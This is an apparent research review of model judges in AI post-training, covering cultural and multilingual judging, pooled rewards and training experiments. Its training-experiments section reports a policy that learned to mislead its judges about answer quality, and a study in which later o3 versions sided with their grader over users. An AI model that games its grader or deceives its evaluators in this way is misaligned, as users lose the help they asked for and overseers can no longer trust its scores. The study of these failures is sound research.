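Human raters who follow a developer's guidelines are also applying someone else's standard, so replacing them with a model judge changes less than it might seem. But it may remove their resistance to bad rules. Berlin and Swanda treat a rater's reliance on intuition as a source of error, which it often is, but a rater who ignores a rule because it gives an absurd result has found a problem with the rule. A model judge that follows the policy faithfully won't reveal that problem, especially if other judges do the same.

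Another experiment by Rein and colleagues tested both whether models can apply the clinicians' criteria and whether they prefer replies that meet them. When a model's reply had failed a criterion, the researchers showed the model that reply beside one that met it. The models could usually identify the reply that met the criterion when given the criterion, but usually chose their own when asked only which message was better. Cases where a model did both accounted for 85% of the points the models had lost, while failure to apply the criterion accounted for only 4%.

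Part of this was due to the style of the clinicians' replies. The models chose the alternative to their own reply 10% of the time when a clinician wrote it and 34% of the time when another model did, so they still mostly preferred their own. A model that applies clinicians' criteria accurately might therefore omit some of them when writing its own rubric. Clinicians reworded 88.5% of the criteria in the rubrics that a model drafted for *DistressBench* and added 1,731 new ones, although the drafts came from a small, inexpensive model.

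The clinicians aren't necessarily right. The models often produced justifications for their omissions, most often when they had left out a crisis resource or safety step. One of the psychiatrists in the study by Jafari and colleagues likewise worried that a safe but generic reply could make a person close the chat and never try again. *DistressBench* can't show whether a hotline number helps or puts off someone who has only hinted at despair, because all its users were simulated.

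## Cultural appropriateness: whose judgment a model judge reproduces

When a model judge rates cultural appropriateness, the people whose verdicts it should match may live in different countries and have opposite reactions to the same sentence. Suppose a user asks for a story that opens on a warm evening in the city, and the model writes that the air smells of jasmine. This is a pleasant detail if the story is set in Los Angeles but a mistake if it is set in Jakarta, because Indonesian readers associate the scent with funerals and ceremonies, according to *JuICE* (2026), a benchmark of cultural errors.

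A model may be unable to say what jasmine means in Indonesia, or it may answer correctly when asked but still misuse jasmine in the story. As a judge, it may miss the mistake in another model's story. Quizzes about customs test only whether a model can identify a norm when asked. A model judge in post-training has to find the mistake in text it didn't write, usually without being told which norm to check.

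### Noticing mistakes in another model's answer

Model judges agree well with human annotators when they are given the cultural norm to apply. In *The Culture Within* (2026), two judges checked whether answers followed a documented norm, and each matched human annotators on about 86% of 105 labels (kappa 0.72 and 0.73). When a judge disagreed with the annotators, it was usually stricter.

Judges do much worse when they have to find the problem themselves. For *JuICE*, 44 native speakers from the United States, South Korea, Indonesia and Bangladesh, along with two models, marked faulty passages in 1,050 stories, lists of ideas and pieces of advice. A passage counted as an error only if every native speaker who checked it agreed. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best judge, found 55% of these errors, and 46% of the passages it flagged were errors by this standard. The 46% is probably too low, since a flagged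 passage that divided the native speakers counted as a false alarm. The judges were worst at noticing important omissions. The six strongest found 19–31% of them, compared with 38–69% of factual errors about a culture.

A judge's accuracy also depends on the community. Ochieng, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Cultural Alignment*, generated 199 illustrated stories about living with diabetes, in which invented members of five African communities describe their daily lives. Nineteen people from those communities and five model judges scored the stories from 0 to 100:

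| Community | Agreement among local raters (1 is perfect) | Correlation between judges and local raters |
|---|---|---|
| Hausa (Nigeria) | 0.81 | 0.67–0.80 |
| Luo (Kenya) | 0.60–0.63 | 0.82–0.89 |
| Kikuyu (Kenya) | 0.60–0.63 | 0.50–0.64 |
| AmaXhosa (South Africa) | 0.60–0.63 | 0.26–0.40 |
| Xichangana (Mozambique) | 0.33 | 0.39–0.51 |

The judges tracked the Luo scores closely and the AmaXhosa scores hardly at all. Luo raters agreed among themselves about as well as AmaXhosa raters did, so disagreement among raters doesn't explain the difference. A developer who had checked the judges only on Luo stories would have had no reason to expect such a poor match with the AmaXhosa scores.

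The judges also gave the Xichangana stories 60–69 points on average, while local raters gave them 24.5. The raters complained about Portuguese with Brazilian verb forms and about a character who wore a hat in a hospital, which they consider disrespectful. Overrating every story equally would do little harm in training, which compares answers to the same prompt, but it could lead a developer to think a model was ready for release in Mozambique.

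*Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (2026) compared the scores that Gemini 2.0 Flash, acting as a judge, and a single human annotator gave to 1,238 answers. The two agreed closely on one of four criteria (weighted kappa 0.83) and barely more than chance on two others (0.10 and 0.11). On those two, the annotator gave nearly every answer a zero, and Gemini's average score was about ten times the annotator's.

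Some judges seem to respond to superficial cues. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, built a benchmark of 8,576 questions from ten cultures, each with one good answer and three that models had written from mismatched cultural notes. The best judge picked the good answer 76.5% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. When the researchers edited some of the answers, the best judges' scores changed most if the edit altered the cultural content. Weaker judges' scores changed more if the edit only removed the culture's name, translated the answer or rephrased it. A policy trained against one of these weaker judges might learn to mention the country more often instead of learning its customs.

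### Judging in other languages

A judge may also give different verdicts on the same answer in Telugu and in Spanish. Fu and Liu (2025), in *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, gave five judges, including GPT-4o, correct answers in 25 languages, with up to 20 languages per task. The right verdict was the same in every language, but agreement between languages, corrected for chance, averaged only about 0.3.

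The low agreement scores sound worse than they are, because some judges gave nearly every answer the same verdict. GPT-3.5 scored 0.14 on a set of reading questions, but it accepted 97.7% of the answers, which implies that its verdicts in any two languages matched about 96% of the time. GPT-4o had the highest agreement in the study, 0.54 on summaries, but its verdicts there matched only about 79% of the time. Consistency was worst in languages with little training text. Consistency across languages does not show whether native speakers would agree with the judge. On WritingPreferenceBench, most judges matched annotators slightly less often in Chinese than in English.

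Researchers often skip the comparison with native speakers in the languages where they most need it. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) reviewed 33 papers that used model judges in multilingual work. Twenty-three compared the judge with human or reference labels in at least one language, though that language was sometimes English. One team built a judge for dialogue in five languages but compared it with human judgments only in English. Eight papers neither made such a comparison nor tested the judge's consistency, and three of those eight used model judges on text in low-resource languages.

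### When both groups know what they are looking at

Even a careful check against people leaves open which people to ask. In *Jury Duty*, Lee, Sharma and colleagues (2026) studied judgments of pictures that mean different things to Americans and mainland Chinese. Their example is convenience-store food, which Americans associate with low quality and Chinese people with fresh, reliable meals. Five raters from each country scored 626 generated pictures of food, clothing and buildings on a five-point scale.

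Each group was consistent, and both recognized which culture a picture came from. But the two groups' average scores had a correlation of −0.12, so no single judge could match both. A judge that gave every picture the average of the two groups' scores would correlate with each group at only about 0.66, assuming both groups' scores varied equally. The researchers wrote the questions to divide the groups, so the result doesn't show how often such conflicts arise in ordinary use.

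Six model judges, three from American developers and three from Chinese ones, scored closer to the Chinese raters, with an average error of 1.03 points against the Chinese scores and 1.37 against the American ones. Leniency explains part of this gap, because the judges rarely gave a 1 or a 2 and the Chinese raters were usually more generous on the disputed pictures. A lenient judge can therefore seem to share a culture's standards only because that culture's raters were lenient about the items in the test. Lee and colleagues conclude that some of the gap remains after allowing for leniency.

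Evidence of differences among more countries is weaker. Ayad, Mitra and Mukherji (2026), in *CuBEs*, asked five lay raters in each of 12 countries to judge short scenes, for example whether an assistant that helps with a practical task has endorsed the delusion behind it. The majorities in all 12 countries agreed on only one of 11 questions, but panels of five are too small for this to be strong evidence that the countries differ. Even if the countries were identical and 60% of people in each gave the same answer to a yes-or-no question, the majorities of 12 such panels would all agree only about 1% of the time. A model had also adapted the scenes to each culture, so some of the differences may come from the scenes. The best model judge, Claude Opus 4.5, reached a weighted kappa of 0.63 with the panels' majorities.

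### Differences within countries

Larger collections of preferences suggest that nationality is often a poor guide to what a person wants. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), an early example, collected 8,011 conversations between 21 models and 1,500 people born in 75 countries. The models' rankings varied by region. Llama 7B placed seven ranks lower among people in Asia than overall, and Mistral 7B placed seven ranks higher among people in Africa. But the rankings also shifted a good deal between random samples of 100 people, so chance may account for some of the regional differences. No model suited most people. When people in the American sample saw the most popular model's reply alongside three others, they chose it only 45% of the time.

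*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday requests and chose among four replies, three of which the researchers had selected to express different values. In the paper's illustration, a user writes about struggling with a loss, and one reply draws on the user's faith while another says that healing takes time. The researchers measured preferences on two dimensions, traditional versus secular values and economic and physical security versus self-expression. People within each country differed widely on both, but the dimensions did not explain significant variation between countries.

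Ordinary preference data would have hidden much of this variety. Developers usually ask people to compare several answers drawn independently from one or more models. In English, all 21 models in the study mostly gave secular, self-expressive answers, and on average a set of four answers from one model included a traditional one only 15% of the time. A religious rater who sees four secular condolences can only pick the least bad one, and the data will record a preference for a secular reply. A model judge wouldn't help, since it would be given the same four answers.

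Asking a model to write four answers that express diverse values raised that figure from 15% to 60%. In training experiments, models learned a chosen set of values much better from these varied answers, although a single GPT-4o judge both picked the preferred answers and graded the results. Zhang, Milli and colleagues then used the method to collect the Community Alignment dataset, which contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries.

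### How a pooled reward erases a minority

Training on a varied dataset can still lose a minority's preference. Suppose 70% of raters prefer the secular condolence and 30% the religious one. A Bradley–Terry reward model fitted to all their choices scores the secular one higher by ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. The minority still affects this gap, because unanimous raters would have produced a much larger one.

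Training then removes most of what is left. In the idealized version of reinforcement learning described earlier, where λ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the original model, a policy that started out giving both replies equally often ends up giving the secular one with probability

$$P(\text{secular}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-0.85/\lambda}}.$$

This is 70% when λ is 1, 98.6% when λ is 0.2 and 99.98% when λ is 0.1. At the two lower values, the religious reply almost disappears, even though nearly a third of raters preferred it.

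With a random 70/30 mix, users would get the reply they prefer 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time, compared with 70% if the model always gave the secular reply. Optimizing the pooled reward therefore leads to the best policy for a model that knows nothing about its users. To do better, the model needs some sign of who is asking, and developers need data that link choices to people. Majority labels in safety data also discard that link.

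A separate reward for each country helps only if the disagreement is between countries. If everyone who preferred the secular reply were French and everyone who preferred the religious one were Indian, two rewards would satisfy everybody. If 70% of people in each country preferred the secular reply, both rewards would favor it, and the other 30% in each country would still get the reply they didn't prefer. The survey's results for broad values look more like a split within each country.

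Kirk and colleagues found a related effect when they used real ratings to simulate a panel of 100 Americans choosing one model for everyone. An all-white panel tended to serve the population slightly better on average than a representative one, so a developer who looked only at the average would have preferred it. But people who weren't white were worse off under the all-white panel.

### Substitutes for local raters

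The simplest substitute is to tell a judge to answer as a member of the group. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, judges had an average error of 0.81 points when the assigned identity matched the culture in the picture and 1.09 when it didn't. But even when told to be American, five of the six judges scored Chinese pictures more like the Chinese raters than the American ones. Americans gave 213 of the pictures an average of 2 or less, but even the most effective American identity produced scores that low only 22–27% of the time. Showing the judges five pictures with real raters' scores increased this bias.

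Simulated people may also be blander or more stereotyped than real ones. Zhang, Milli and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, which argues that models standing in for human participants can misrepresent identity groups and flatten the differences within them. The African stories offer more direct evidence, because a model wrote each one in the voice of a community member with a detailed profile. Of the passages that local readers marked, they judged 86% to be a good cultural fit. But readers from three communities outside Zimbabwe found sadza, a Zimbabwean food, in their stories, and an AmaXhosa reader said that people from any culture could have told one of the stories. This is evidence about how models write, but a model judge with the same generic idea of an AmaXhosa reader would probably miss these faults.

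Fitting a judge to each community looks more promising, since the humor judges trained on one audience's votes predicted that audience best. Ochieng and colleagues recommend checking judges against each community separately, though they didn't test judges calibrated this way. Such checks take a lot of work, as their raters practiced on 20 stories for a week before scoring 40 more. The study also had only about four raters per community, who cannot represent everyone in it.

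Written norms are easier to reuse, and the 86% agreement in *The Culture Within* suggests that they work when the relevant norm is on the list, but they can mislead when it isn't. In *JuICE*, a checker approved a claim that Korean bakeries put black garlic in chocolate truffles and ice cream, because it seemed to fit a documented norm that Korean garlic bread is often sweet. Korean annotators said that no such desserts exist. General guidance also had limited value. Giving one judge definitions and examples of each type of error raised the share of errors it found from 34% to 39%, but the share of its flags that were correct fell from 60% to 52%.

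Judges can also write the local criteria themselves. Zhang, Chen and colleagues trained a small judge to do this before choosing an answer, and its score on their benchmark rose from 62.6% to 78.8%. But when they retrained a comparable judge on the same data with an existing method, it reached 75.5%, so most of the gain probably came from the data.

Defenders of simulated raters can reply that real rater pools are unrepresentative too. PRISM's participants are disproportionately white, Western and educated, and all speak English. *JuICE* recruited many of its annotators through universities. HH, an early preference dataset from Anthropic, contains 169,352 English comparisons made by just 115 people. A model trained on text from much of the world may well have more information about Indonesian funerals than those 115 people did.

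This is a good argument against treating any one group of raters as the standard, but it doesn't show that simulated groups are accurate. If developers record who their raters are, they can see who is missing and recruit them. They still have to ask Xichangana readers to find out whether a simulated Xichangana reader is realistic.

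## Training experiments: what happens when a model is optimized against a model judge

Most of the evidence so far comes from agreement tests on fixed sets of texts, but several research groups have also trained policies against model judges and examined the output. Some of these policies wrote stories that human readers judged to be better, while others learned to get high scores for text that no reader would want.

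### Why a high agreement score can mislead

Most of these experiments used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a popular form of reinforcement learning that compares each answer's score with the scores of the other answers to the same prompt:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly training promotes or discourages that answer. Suppose a policy writes eight equally good eulogies, and the judge gives seven of them 7.0 and the eighth 7.1 because it ends wistfully. The eighth gets an advantage of about 2.5. A score of 9.0 would give it the same advantage, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of the gap. A bias that changes at most a few verdicts in an agreement test can therefore push the policy in the same direction at every step. Some versions of the method, including the one Motwani and colleagues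 used for their stories, omit this division.

Agreement tests also cover far fewer outputs than training does. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, tested their judges on 738 outputs and then trained policies for up to 1,200 steps, during which a judge scored more than a million answers. If a kind of answer appears once in 10,000 outputs, a test of 738 has a 93% chance of missing it. The same kind of answer would appear at least a hundred times in training, and if the judge overrates it, each appearance makes the policy more likely to produce it again.

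Even when a judge correctly applies a good criterion, training on that criterion alone can eventually make a model's writing worse overall, because the model starts to sacrifice other qualities for it. Motwani and colleagues trained copies of a small model on one criterion each, such as a coherent plot or well-developed characters. Over 200 steps, the stories kept improving on the chosen criterion, but their overall quality, by the study's automatic measure, peaked at around step 100 and then declined.

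### Judges that imitate a stronger model

Liu and colleagues tested which kind of judge remains reliable when a policy is trained against it. Like Gao and colleagues in their work on overoptimization, they used a "gold" model in place of human raters. Their gold model, OpenAI's open-weight reasoning model gpt-oss-120b, scored answers to a wide range of requests from 0 to 9. They trained smaller judges from the Qwen3 family on about 164,000 of these scores. Some judges gave a score immediately, and others reasoned in writing first. The researchers then trained three small policies against the judges and had the gold model grade the results.

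| Judge (parameters) | Agreement with the gold model (100 is perfect) | Gold score of policies trained against it |
|---|---|---|
| No reasoning (14 billion) | 87.8 | Rose, then fell |
| No reasoning, with rubrics by the gold model (14 billion) | 89.7 | Rose, then fell |
| Reasoning learned by trial and error (4 billion) | 85.1 | Rose, then fell |
| Reasoning first copied from the gold model (4 billion) | 85.9 | Kept rising |
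| Reasoning first copied from the gold model (8 billion) | 89.3 | Kept rising |

A judge's agreement score barely predicted how training turned out. Training against the judge with the highest agreement produced policies that hacked it, and two judges whose agreement differed by less than a point produced opposite results. Using a larger judge without reasoning only delayed the decline, and penalizing the policy for moving away from its starting point didn't prevent it.

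The high gold scores in the last two rows do not show that reasoning solves the problem. Scores in those runs climbed slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then rose sharply. When Liu and colleagues read the outputs to find out why, they saw that the policy they examined had stopped doing what users asked and instead wrote text that misled the judge about the quality of the answer. They found this tactic in all of the roughly 100 outputs they checked. They also rewrote the gold model's instructions to warn about the tactic, but it still gave the outputs high scores.

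The tactic worked on other judges too. Arena-Hard is a benchmark on which GPT-4.1 compares a model's answers with those of a reference model. The deceptive policy had only 8 billion parameters and had never trained against GPT-4.1, but it scored 89.6% on the creative writing prompts, slightly above DeepSeek-R1 and not far below o3's 92.4%. It scored only 39.1% on the harder general prompts. A second policy, trained against a judge that made pairwise comparisons, also relied on deception and scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on the hard prompts. Policies that started from the two Qwen models did less well on the benchmark, so training doesn't always produce a tactic this effective.

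The experiment used the gold model as its standard throughout, with no human judgment. By that standard, the judges that copied the gold model's reasoning succeeded, because the gold model gave high scores to the policies trained against them. The judges without reasoning failed because they drifted away from the gold model. The reasoning judges stayed close to it, but both they and the gold model were wrong. Comparing judges could not have revealed this, however many outputs the comparison covered, but a person reading a single output would have noticed at once. Human reading is therefore a safeguard against deception this crude that takes very little effort. A policy that had merely become a little too wistful would be much harder to catch by reading a few samples.

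Current judges may be harder to fool than gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1, which date from 2025, but current policies are also far more capable than the 8-billion-parameter model that fooled them. Liu and colleagues suggest training judges on deceptive outputs, updating their instructions and using several judges together. Using several judges would help only if they made different mistakes, and Hossain and colleagues found that frontier judges largely make the same ones.

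### Rubrics relearned from published writing

In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues at Meta (2026) used published human writing in place of the gold model. They removed one section, such as the introduction, from good academic papers and had Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 write a replacement of about the same length. The same two models then judged which version was better, and they chose the model's section over the original in 63.5–84.6% of comparisons, depending on which model wrote and which judged. Rubrics that a model had written for each paper in the usual way made this worse, with the model's section scoring higher every time.

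The rubrics were mostly lists of claims, methods and results that the section should mention. They rewarded an introduction that crammed in the whole paper and penalized authors for details they had deliberately left out.

Li and colleagues took it for granted that the published section was better, and some of the judges' choices may have been right, since plenty of published introductions are mediocre. But a judge that picks the model every time cannot teach a policy to write more like an expert. The researchers' remedy was to change the rubrics until the experts won:

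1. Take a piece of expert writing and split it into a context (the paper without its introduction) and a continuation (the introduction).
2. Have a model write its own continuation from the same context.
3. Give a language model general instructions for writing rubrics, and have it write a rubric for this context without seeing either continuation.
4. Have a judge score both continuations against the rubric, and subtract the model's score from the expert's.
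5. Show another model the instructions, the average gap and the cases in which the expert lost, and ask it to revise the instructions so that the gap widens. The revision must do this by rewarding real quality, not by picking up superficial signs of machine writing, and it must stay within a length limit.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 several times and keep the best version of the instructions.
7. Train the policy against the resulting rubrics, then return to step 2 with the trained policy as the writer. Stop when no revision can open a gap.

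In a first trial with 13 papers, this procedure raised the authors' average score on held-out papers from 3.4 to 5.0 and lowered the model's from 7.6 to 2.7. The new rubrics rewarded concise writing, careful selection and details that belonged in that particular section. The method needs no new labels, but it relies on people to provide examples of good work and to identify them through prizes and quality ratings.

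Such rubrics may learn to recognize machine prose rather than good prose, since the AI detector Pangram also ranks human writing first every time. The request in step 5 discourages this but can't rule it out. Comparing human papers of different quality gives better evidence. The human text outscored GPT-5.6's by 1.39 points for high-quality papers, 0.95 for medium ones and 0.37 for poor ones. A pure detector of machine prose would have favored the human text about equally in all three groups.

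Li and colleagues then trained Qwen3.5-27B, a mid-sized open model, using a much larger Qwen model as the judge. GPT-5.6 graded the results on a scale where the human text scores 10. For academic sections, Qwen3.5-27B had two rounds of training, and GPT-5.6 then graded it on a third set of rubrics it hadn't trained on. Its score rose from 8.4 to 9.6, level with Claude 5.5 Opus. For continuations of published fiction, a single round raised its score from 2.8 to 8.2, above the best frontier model's 6.8.

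The researchers also compared outputs themselves, without knowing which model had written each one. They preferred the trained model's academic sections to the untrained model's by 16 to 2, and its stories by 19 to 1, margins that are very unlikely to be due to chance. They knew the academic subjects thoroughly because the sections came from their own papers, but they had also designed the method and presumably shared the taste it was meant to instill. They compared the trained model only with its untrained version, not with the human originals or a frontier model. The comparisons therefore confirm that the training improved the model, but not that it writes almost as well as published authors, as a score of 9.6 might suggest.

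The trained models also showed signs of overfitting. After the first round of training alone, the policy scored 11.0 on the first set of rubrics, higher than the human authors, but its score on the second set fell from 10.4 to 7.0. Some of that drop was inevitable, because the second set targeted whatever this policy still did badly. In the fiction experiment, the policy's sentences grew to an average of 27 words, compared with 17 for the human authors and 13 for the untrained model, but the rubric scores barely reflected the difference. When the researchers added a program-computed reward for matching the human authors' sentence lengths and punctuation, the average fell to 20 words and the rubric score stayed at 8.2. Such a reward is easy to add, but it corrects only habits that someone has thought to measure.

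The method did much less on Wikipedia articles, where the policy's score rose from 2.7 to 4.0, while GPT-5.6 scored 8.9. Li and colleagues suspect that the model or the training judge was too weak. They found that a weak judge can misapply even good rubrics, since Qwen3.5-27B still ranked model text above human text for both stories and Wikipedia articles when it used the improved rubrics. In *QUBRIC*, judges of very different sizes had produced similar policies from the same rubrics, so judge strength seems to matter more for some kinds of writing than for others. The task may also have limited the gains, because the policy was given only the article's title and a section heading, and rubrics can't supply facts that a mid-sized model lacks.

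### Gains that human readers confirmed

The best evidence that a model can improve without human labels comes from Rubric Curriculum RL, a method from Motwani and colleagues. They trained Qwen3-4B with a frozen copy of itself as the judge, so the model had no stronger teacher. The human contribution to the reward was a list of 13 criteria.

For each prompt, the policy wrote eight stories, and the judge compared every pair. A story's reward was the share of the other seven that it beat. Training began with one criterion and added another every 100 steps, which was about when the single-criterion runs had started to go wrong. The aim was to change the target before the policy learned to exploit it. The newest criterion always counted for half of the reward, and the older ones shared the other half equally.

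The 70.5% preference mentioned earlier came from three professional annotators, who each compared 500 pairs of stories, one by the trained model and one by the original, in random order. All three agreed on 70.8% of the pairs, so any two of them agreed on about 81% on average. That is high for fiction, so they were evidently responding to a real difference. The annotators were not necessarily writers, though.

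Comparing stories mattered more than changing the criteria. The following results show how often GPT-5.2 preferred each trained model's stories to the original's:

| Training method | Preferred to the original |
|---|---|
| All criteria from the start, absolute scores | 57.5% |
| Criteria added one by one, absolute scores | 55.7% |
| All criteria from the start, pairwise comparisons | 69.6% |
| Criteria added one by one, pairwise comparisons | 73.9% |

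The pattern reversed on medical questions, where most of the gain came from adding the criteria gradually. Motwani and colleagues attribute this to the criteria. Without a second answer to compare, a judge can score "lists all side effects" fairly well, but not "has a clear plot". The medical criteria also came from HealthBench's own rubrics, so that experiment relied on more human expertise than the one on stories. Only model graders measured the gains.

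The model started from a low base. Before training, its stories beat those of the untrained 14-billion-parameter version only 1.8% of the time, and afterward they did so 27.9% of the time. One frontier judge, Claude 4.5 Opus, gave the trained model's stories slightly lower rubric scores than the original's (40.0 against 40.8), although it preferred them in 59% of direct comparisons. The experiment shows that a small model can recognize better stories than it usually writes, and can learn from that. It is still unclear whether a frontier model can do the same when its drafts are already competent and its readers have seen thousands like them. According to model judges, the gains grew with the size of the model, and Moonshot AI trained the much larger Kimi K2 partly on its own critiques, as the next section describes.

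*Writer-R1* (Zhao, Zu and colleagues, 2026) used a model to write even the scoring criteria. For each of 19,000 writing requests, Qwen3-32B proposed 15 to 20 criteria, merged them into five to eight, and described what a response had to do to earn each score. The same model wrote the example answers for the early part of training and scored the policy's drafts in the later part. Four experts then scored responses without knowing which model had written each one. Their average score rose from 0.546 to 0.708 for a 4-billion-parameter policy and from 0.592 to 0.741 for an 8-billion-parameter one.

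These gains are nearly as large as those measured by the benchmark's own judge (0.162 against 0.182 for the smaller policy, and 0.149 against 0.158 for the larger). This is encouraging, because model judges could easily have exaggerated the improvement. But the experts had to use the same criteria and scale as the judges, so their scores are more a check on the judges' work than an independent opinion of the writing. Reinforcement learning contributed only a small part of the gain. On the benchmark, the smaller policy went from 0.681 to 0.816 by imitating the best of Qwen3-32B's answers with a rubric in the prompt, and then to 0.863 through reinforcement learning. The trained model also gets a rubric with each new request, an advantage the original model didn't have.

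The third example, *POLARIS* (Rajendhran, Russell and colleagues, 2026), trained a 9-billion-parameter model on long stories, using a frontier model, Gemini 3 Flash, as the judge. The researchers wrote a rubric that rewarded six qualities and penalized ten faults, and they put one published human story into each group of drafts as an example of high-scoring work. A training run cost just under $500, including about $60 for the judge. At Lambert's estimated prices, $60 would pay for at most 60 human comparisons.

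Two annotators rated 60 stories without knowing which model had written them. In their ratings, the trained model beat the original 67.5% of the time (with a margin of error from 55% to 80%) and effectively tied with a model three times its size, beating it 51.2% of the time. In a separate ranking based on Gemini 3 Flash's comparisons, the trained model's lead implies, on the usual Elo scale, win rates of 87% against the original and 68% against the larger model. The comparison is rough because the two sets of prompts were different and the human figures count ties as half a win, but it suggests that Gemini 3 Flash, which provided the reward, rated the improvement higher than people did.

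The annotators' comments may help explain the difference. During development, Rajendhran and colleagues noticed that rewarding qualities such as voice and atmosphere produced purple prose, so they added a penalty for overwrought language. The annotators liked the trained model's ambition and distinctive voice but still found its language heavy, and one said that many of the puns felt "try hard". The penalty had reduced only the overwriting that Gemini 3 Flash detected.

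The human stories seem to have helped modestly. Without them, the trained model scored 49.7 on the study's rubric instead of 52.1. The gap was wider for stories of 8,000 to 12,000 words (37.7 without them, 44.1 with them), which were longer than any in the training data. Each version had only one training run, so chance may explain part of these differences. Training the model to imitate the same human stories, without a judge, made it far worse than before training.

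### Anchoring the reward in people's choices

These experiments used few or no human preference labels. Two others, which built their rewards from such labels, give some idea of what the labels add.

In *Rewarding Creativity* (2026), Li, Lei and colleagues at Alibaba had professional screenwriters compare more than 4,000 pairs of story continuations. They then had Gemini 2.5 Pro judge each pair twice, once in each order, and explain its choice. It agreed with the screenwriters both times on only about 1,400 pairs, roughly a third. The team used its explanations for those pairs to teach a new judge to reason, then trained the judge further on the remaining pairs and on others where several frontier models all agreed. On 500 new pairs, the finished judge agreed with screenwriters 68.3% of the time, compared with 62.0% for Claude Sonnet 4, 60.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 54.1% for a standard reward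 model of the same size.

The team then trained a large story-writing model against this judge, and human annotators compared its stories with other models' on 300 new prompts. They preferred its stories to Gemini 2.5 Pro's in 59.1% of comparisons, preferred Gemini's in 25.4%, and called the rest ties. The most useful comparison was with a model trained in the same way against the standard reward model, since only the reward differed. People preferred the model trained against the new judge 62.7% of the time.

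Here, better agreement did go with better training results, which seems to contradict Liu and colleagues, but the difference in agreement was much larger than in their study. A reward model that agrees with screenwriters 54.1% of the time is barely better than a coin toss, and any judge that reflects their taste should beat it. An agreement test can probably rule out a useless judge, even if it can't show which of two good ones is better.

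It is unclear how much of the improvement came from the screenwriters. According to an appendix, the preference data came from model annotations combined with some human judgments. The team did not report training a judge on the model annotations alone, a comparison that would have settled the question.

In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write rubrics, using people's choices between reports. Sixteen experts with at least a master's degree compared pairs of research reports on more than 5,000 questions. At least three experts judged each pair, and the majority determined which report was preferred. The rubric writer received a reward of +1 when a judge using its rubric gave the preferred report the higher score, and −1 otherwise. Another model also scored each rubric for coherence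 and coverage. Lv and colleagues argue that experts find it much easier to choose between two reports than to write a rubric for every question, and that the trained model can keep writing rubrics for new questions indefinitely.

This approach avoids a weakness in the Meta method. Models wrote both reports in every pair, so a rubric could not earn its reward just by separating machine prose from human prose. The researchers also discarded obviously poor reports, so the rubrics had to capture finer differences. But the experts could choose only between reports that models were already able to write, while published writing can give a policy examples better than any of its own drafts. A developer could combine the two by training a policy toward published work and using people's choices to check that it is learning more than surface features.

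Lv and colleagues used their rubrics to train systems that write research reports, and the systems' scores improved on a benchmark graded by model judges. This shows that the rubrics are useful for raising scores from other model judges. The 16 experts did not evaluate the new reports, so we don't know whether they would prefer them.

### Learning what the grader wants

Besides learning to exploit one judge, a policy may learn a more general tendency to do what it believes its grader wants. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark et al., 2026) studied versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a single training run that included no safety training. The researchers, from OpenAI and the safety organization Apollo Research, taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another. Later versions sided with the grader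 more often.

A model with this tendency doesn't need a particular flaw in the judge to exploit. It behaves well as long as the judge rewards what users want, and the tendency shows only when the judge rewards something else. This may happen quite often in writing or personal advice, because the judge only estimates what people would think. A better judge would make such cases rarer, but it wouldn't stop the model from favoring the judge over the user when they occur. A model could learn to favor human raters over users in the same way.

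In the studies that did ask people, the comparisons used one finished version of each policy, mostly against a weaker or untrained model. They can't show whether readers had already begun to lose interest while the judge's scores were still rising. The studies also differ in how much of the reward came from people and in who evaluated the trained policy:

| Study | Source of the reward | Human input | Final evaluator |
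|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Small judges trained to imitate gpt-oss-120b | None | gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1; the researchers read a sample |
| Li and colleagues (Meta) | A large Qwen model applying relearned rubrics | Published papers, fiction and Wikipedia articles | GPT-5.6; the researchers, in 38 blind comparisons |
| Motwani and colleagues | A frozen copy of the original model | A list of criteria | Three professional annotators; frontier models |
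| Zhao and colleagues | Qwen3-32B, using rubrics it wrote itself | A manual check of the prompts | Four experts; several model judges |
| Rajendhran and colleagues | Gemini 3 Flash | A rubric and 1,388 published stories | Two annotators; frontier models |
| Li and colleagues (Alibaba) | A generative reward model | Screenwriters' choices on more than 4,000 pairs; excerpts from novels | Human annotators, on 300 prompts |
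| Lv and colleagues | A Qwen model applying rubrics learned from preferences | Sixteen experts' choices on more than 5,000 questions | Model judges |

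## What developers disclose about who or what scores their models

Academic groups describe their rewards in detail because they are testing them. Companies that train widely used models disclose much less, although technical reports from several Chinese developers explain how their models help score open-ended answers. Leaked documents from OpenAI show contractors reading and rating ChatGPT's replies.

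### Models that score their own answers

DeepSeek describes the largest move away from human rating. In its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company says it no longer trains conventional reward models for tasks that a program cannot check. Instead, the model being trained scores its own answers against rubrics, and reinforcement learning improves both its judging and its writing. DeepSeek says this works better and needs "only a minimal set of diverse human annotations".

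DeepSeek gives no figures to support that claim in its description of the method. It also doesn't explain how it decides whether a judgment is correct when it trains the judge. It most likely compares the judgment with the human annotations, in which case a small number of human judgments influences every score the judge gives.

A model that judges only its own drafts can't favor them over a rival's, as Gemini did with jokes. But it may prefer its own writing habits and so reward them. Those habits could also spread to other models. DeepSeek trains more than ten specialist models, in fields such as mathematics, coding and instruction following, then trains one final model to imitate them all. The final model can pick up a specialist's mannerisms along with its skills.

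Moonshot AI had built a similar loop the year before. According to *Kimi K2* (2025), it works like this:

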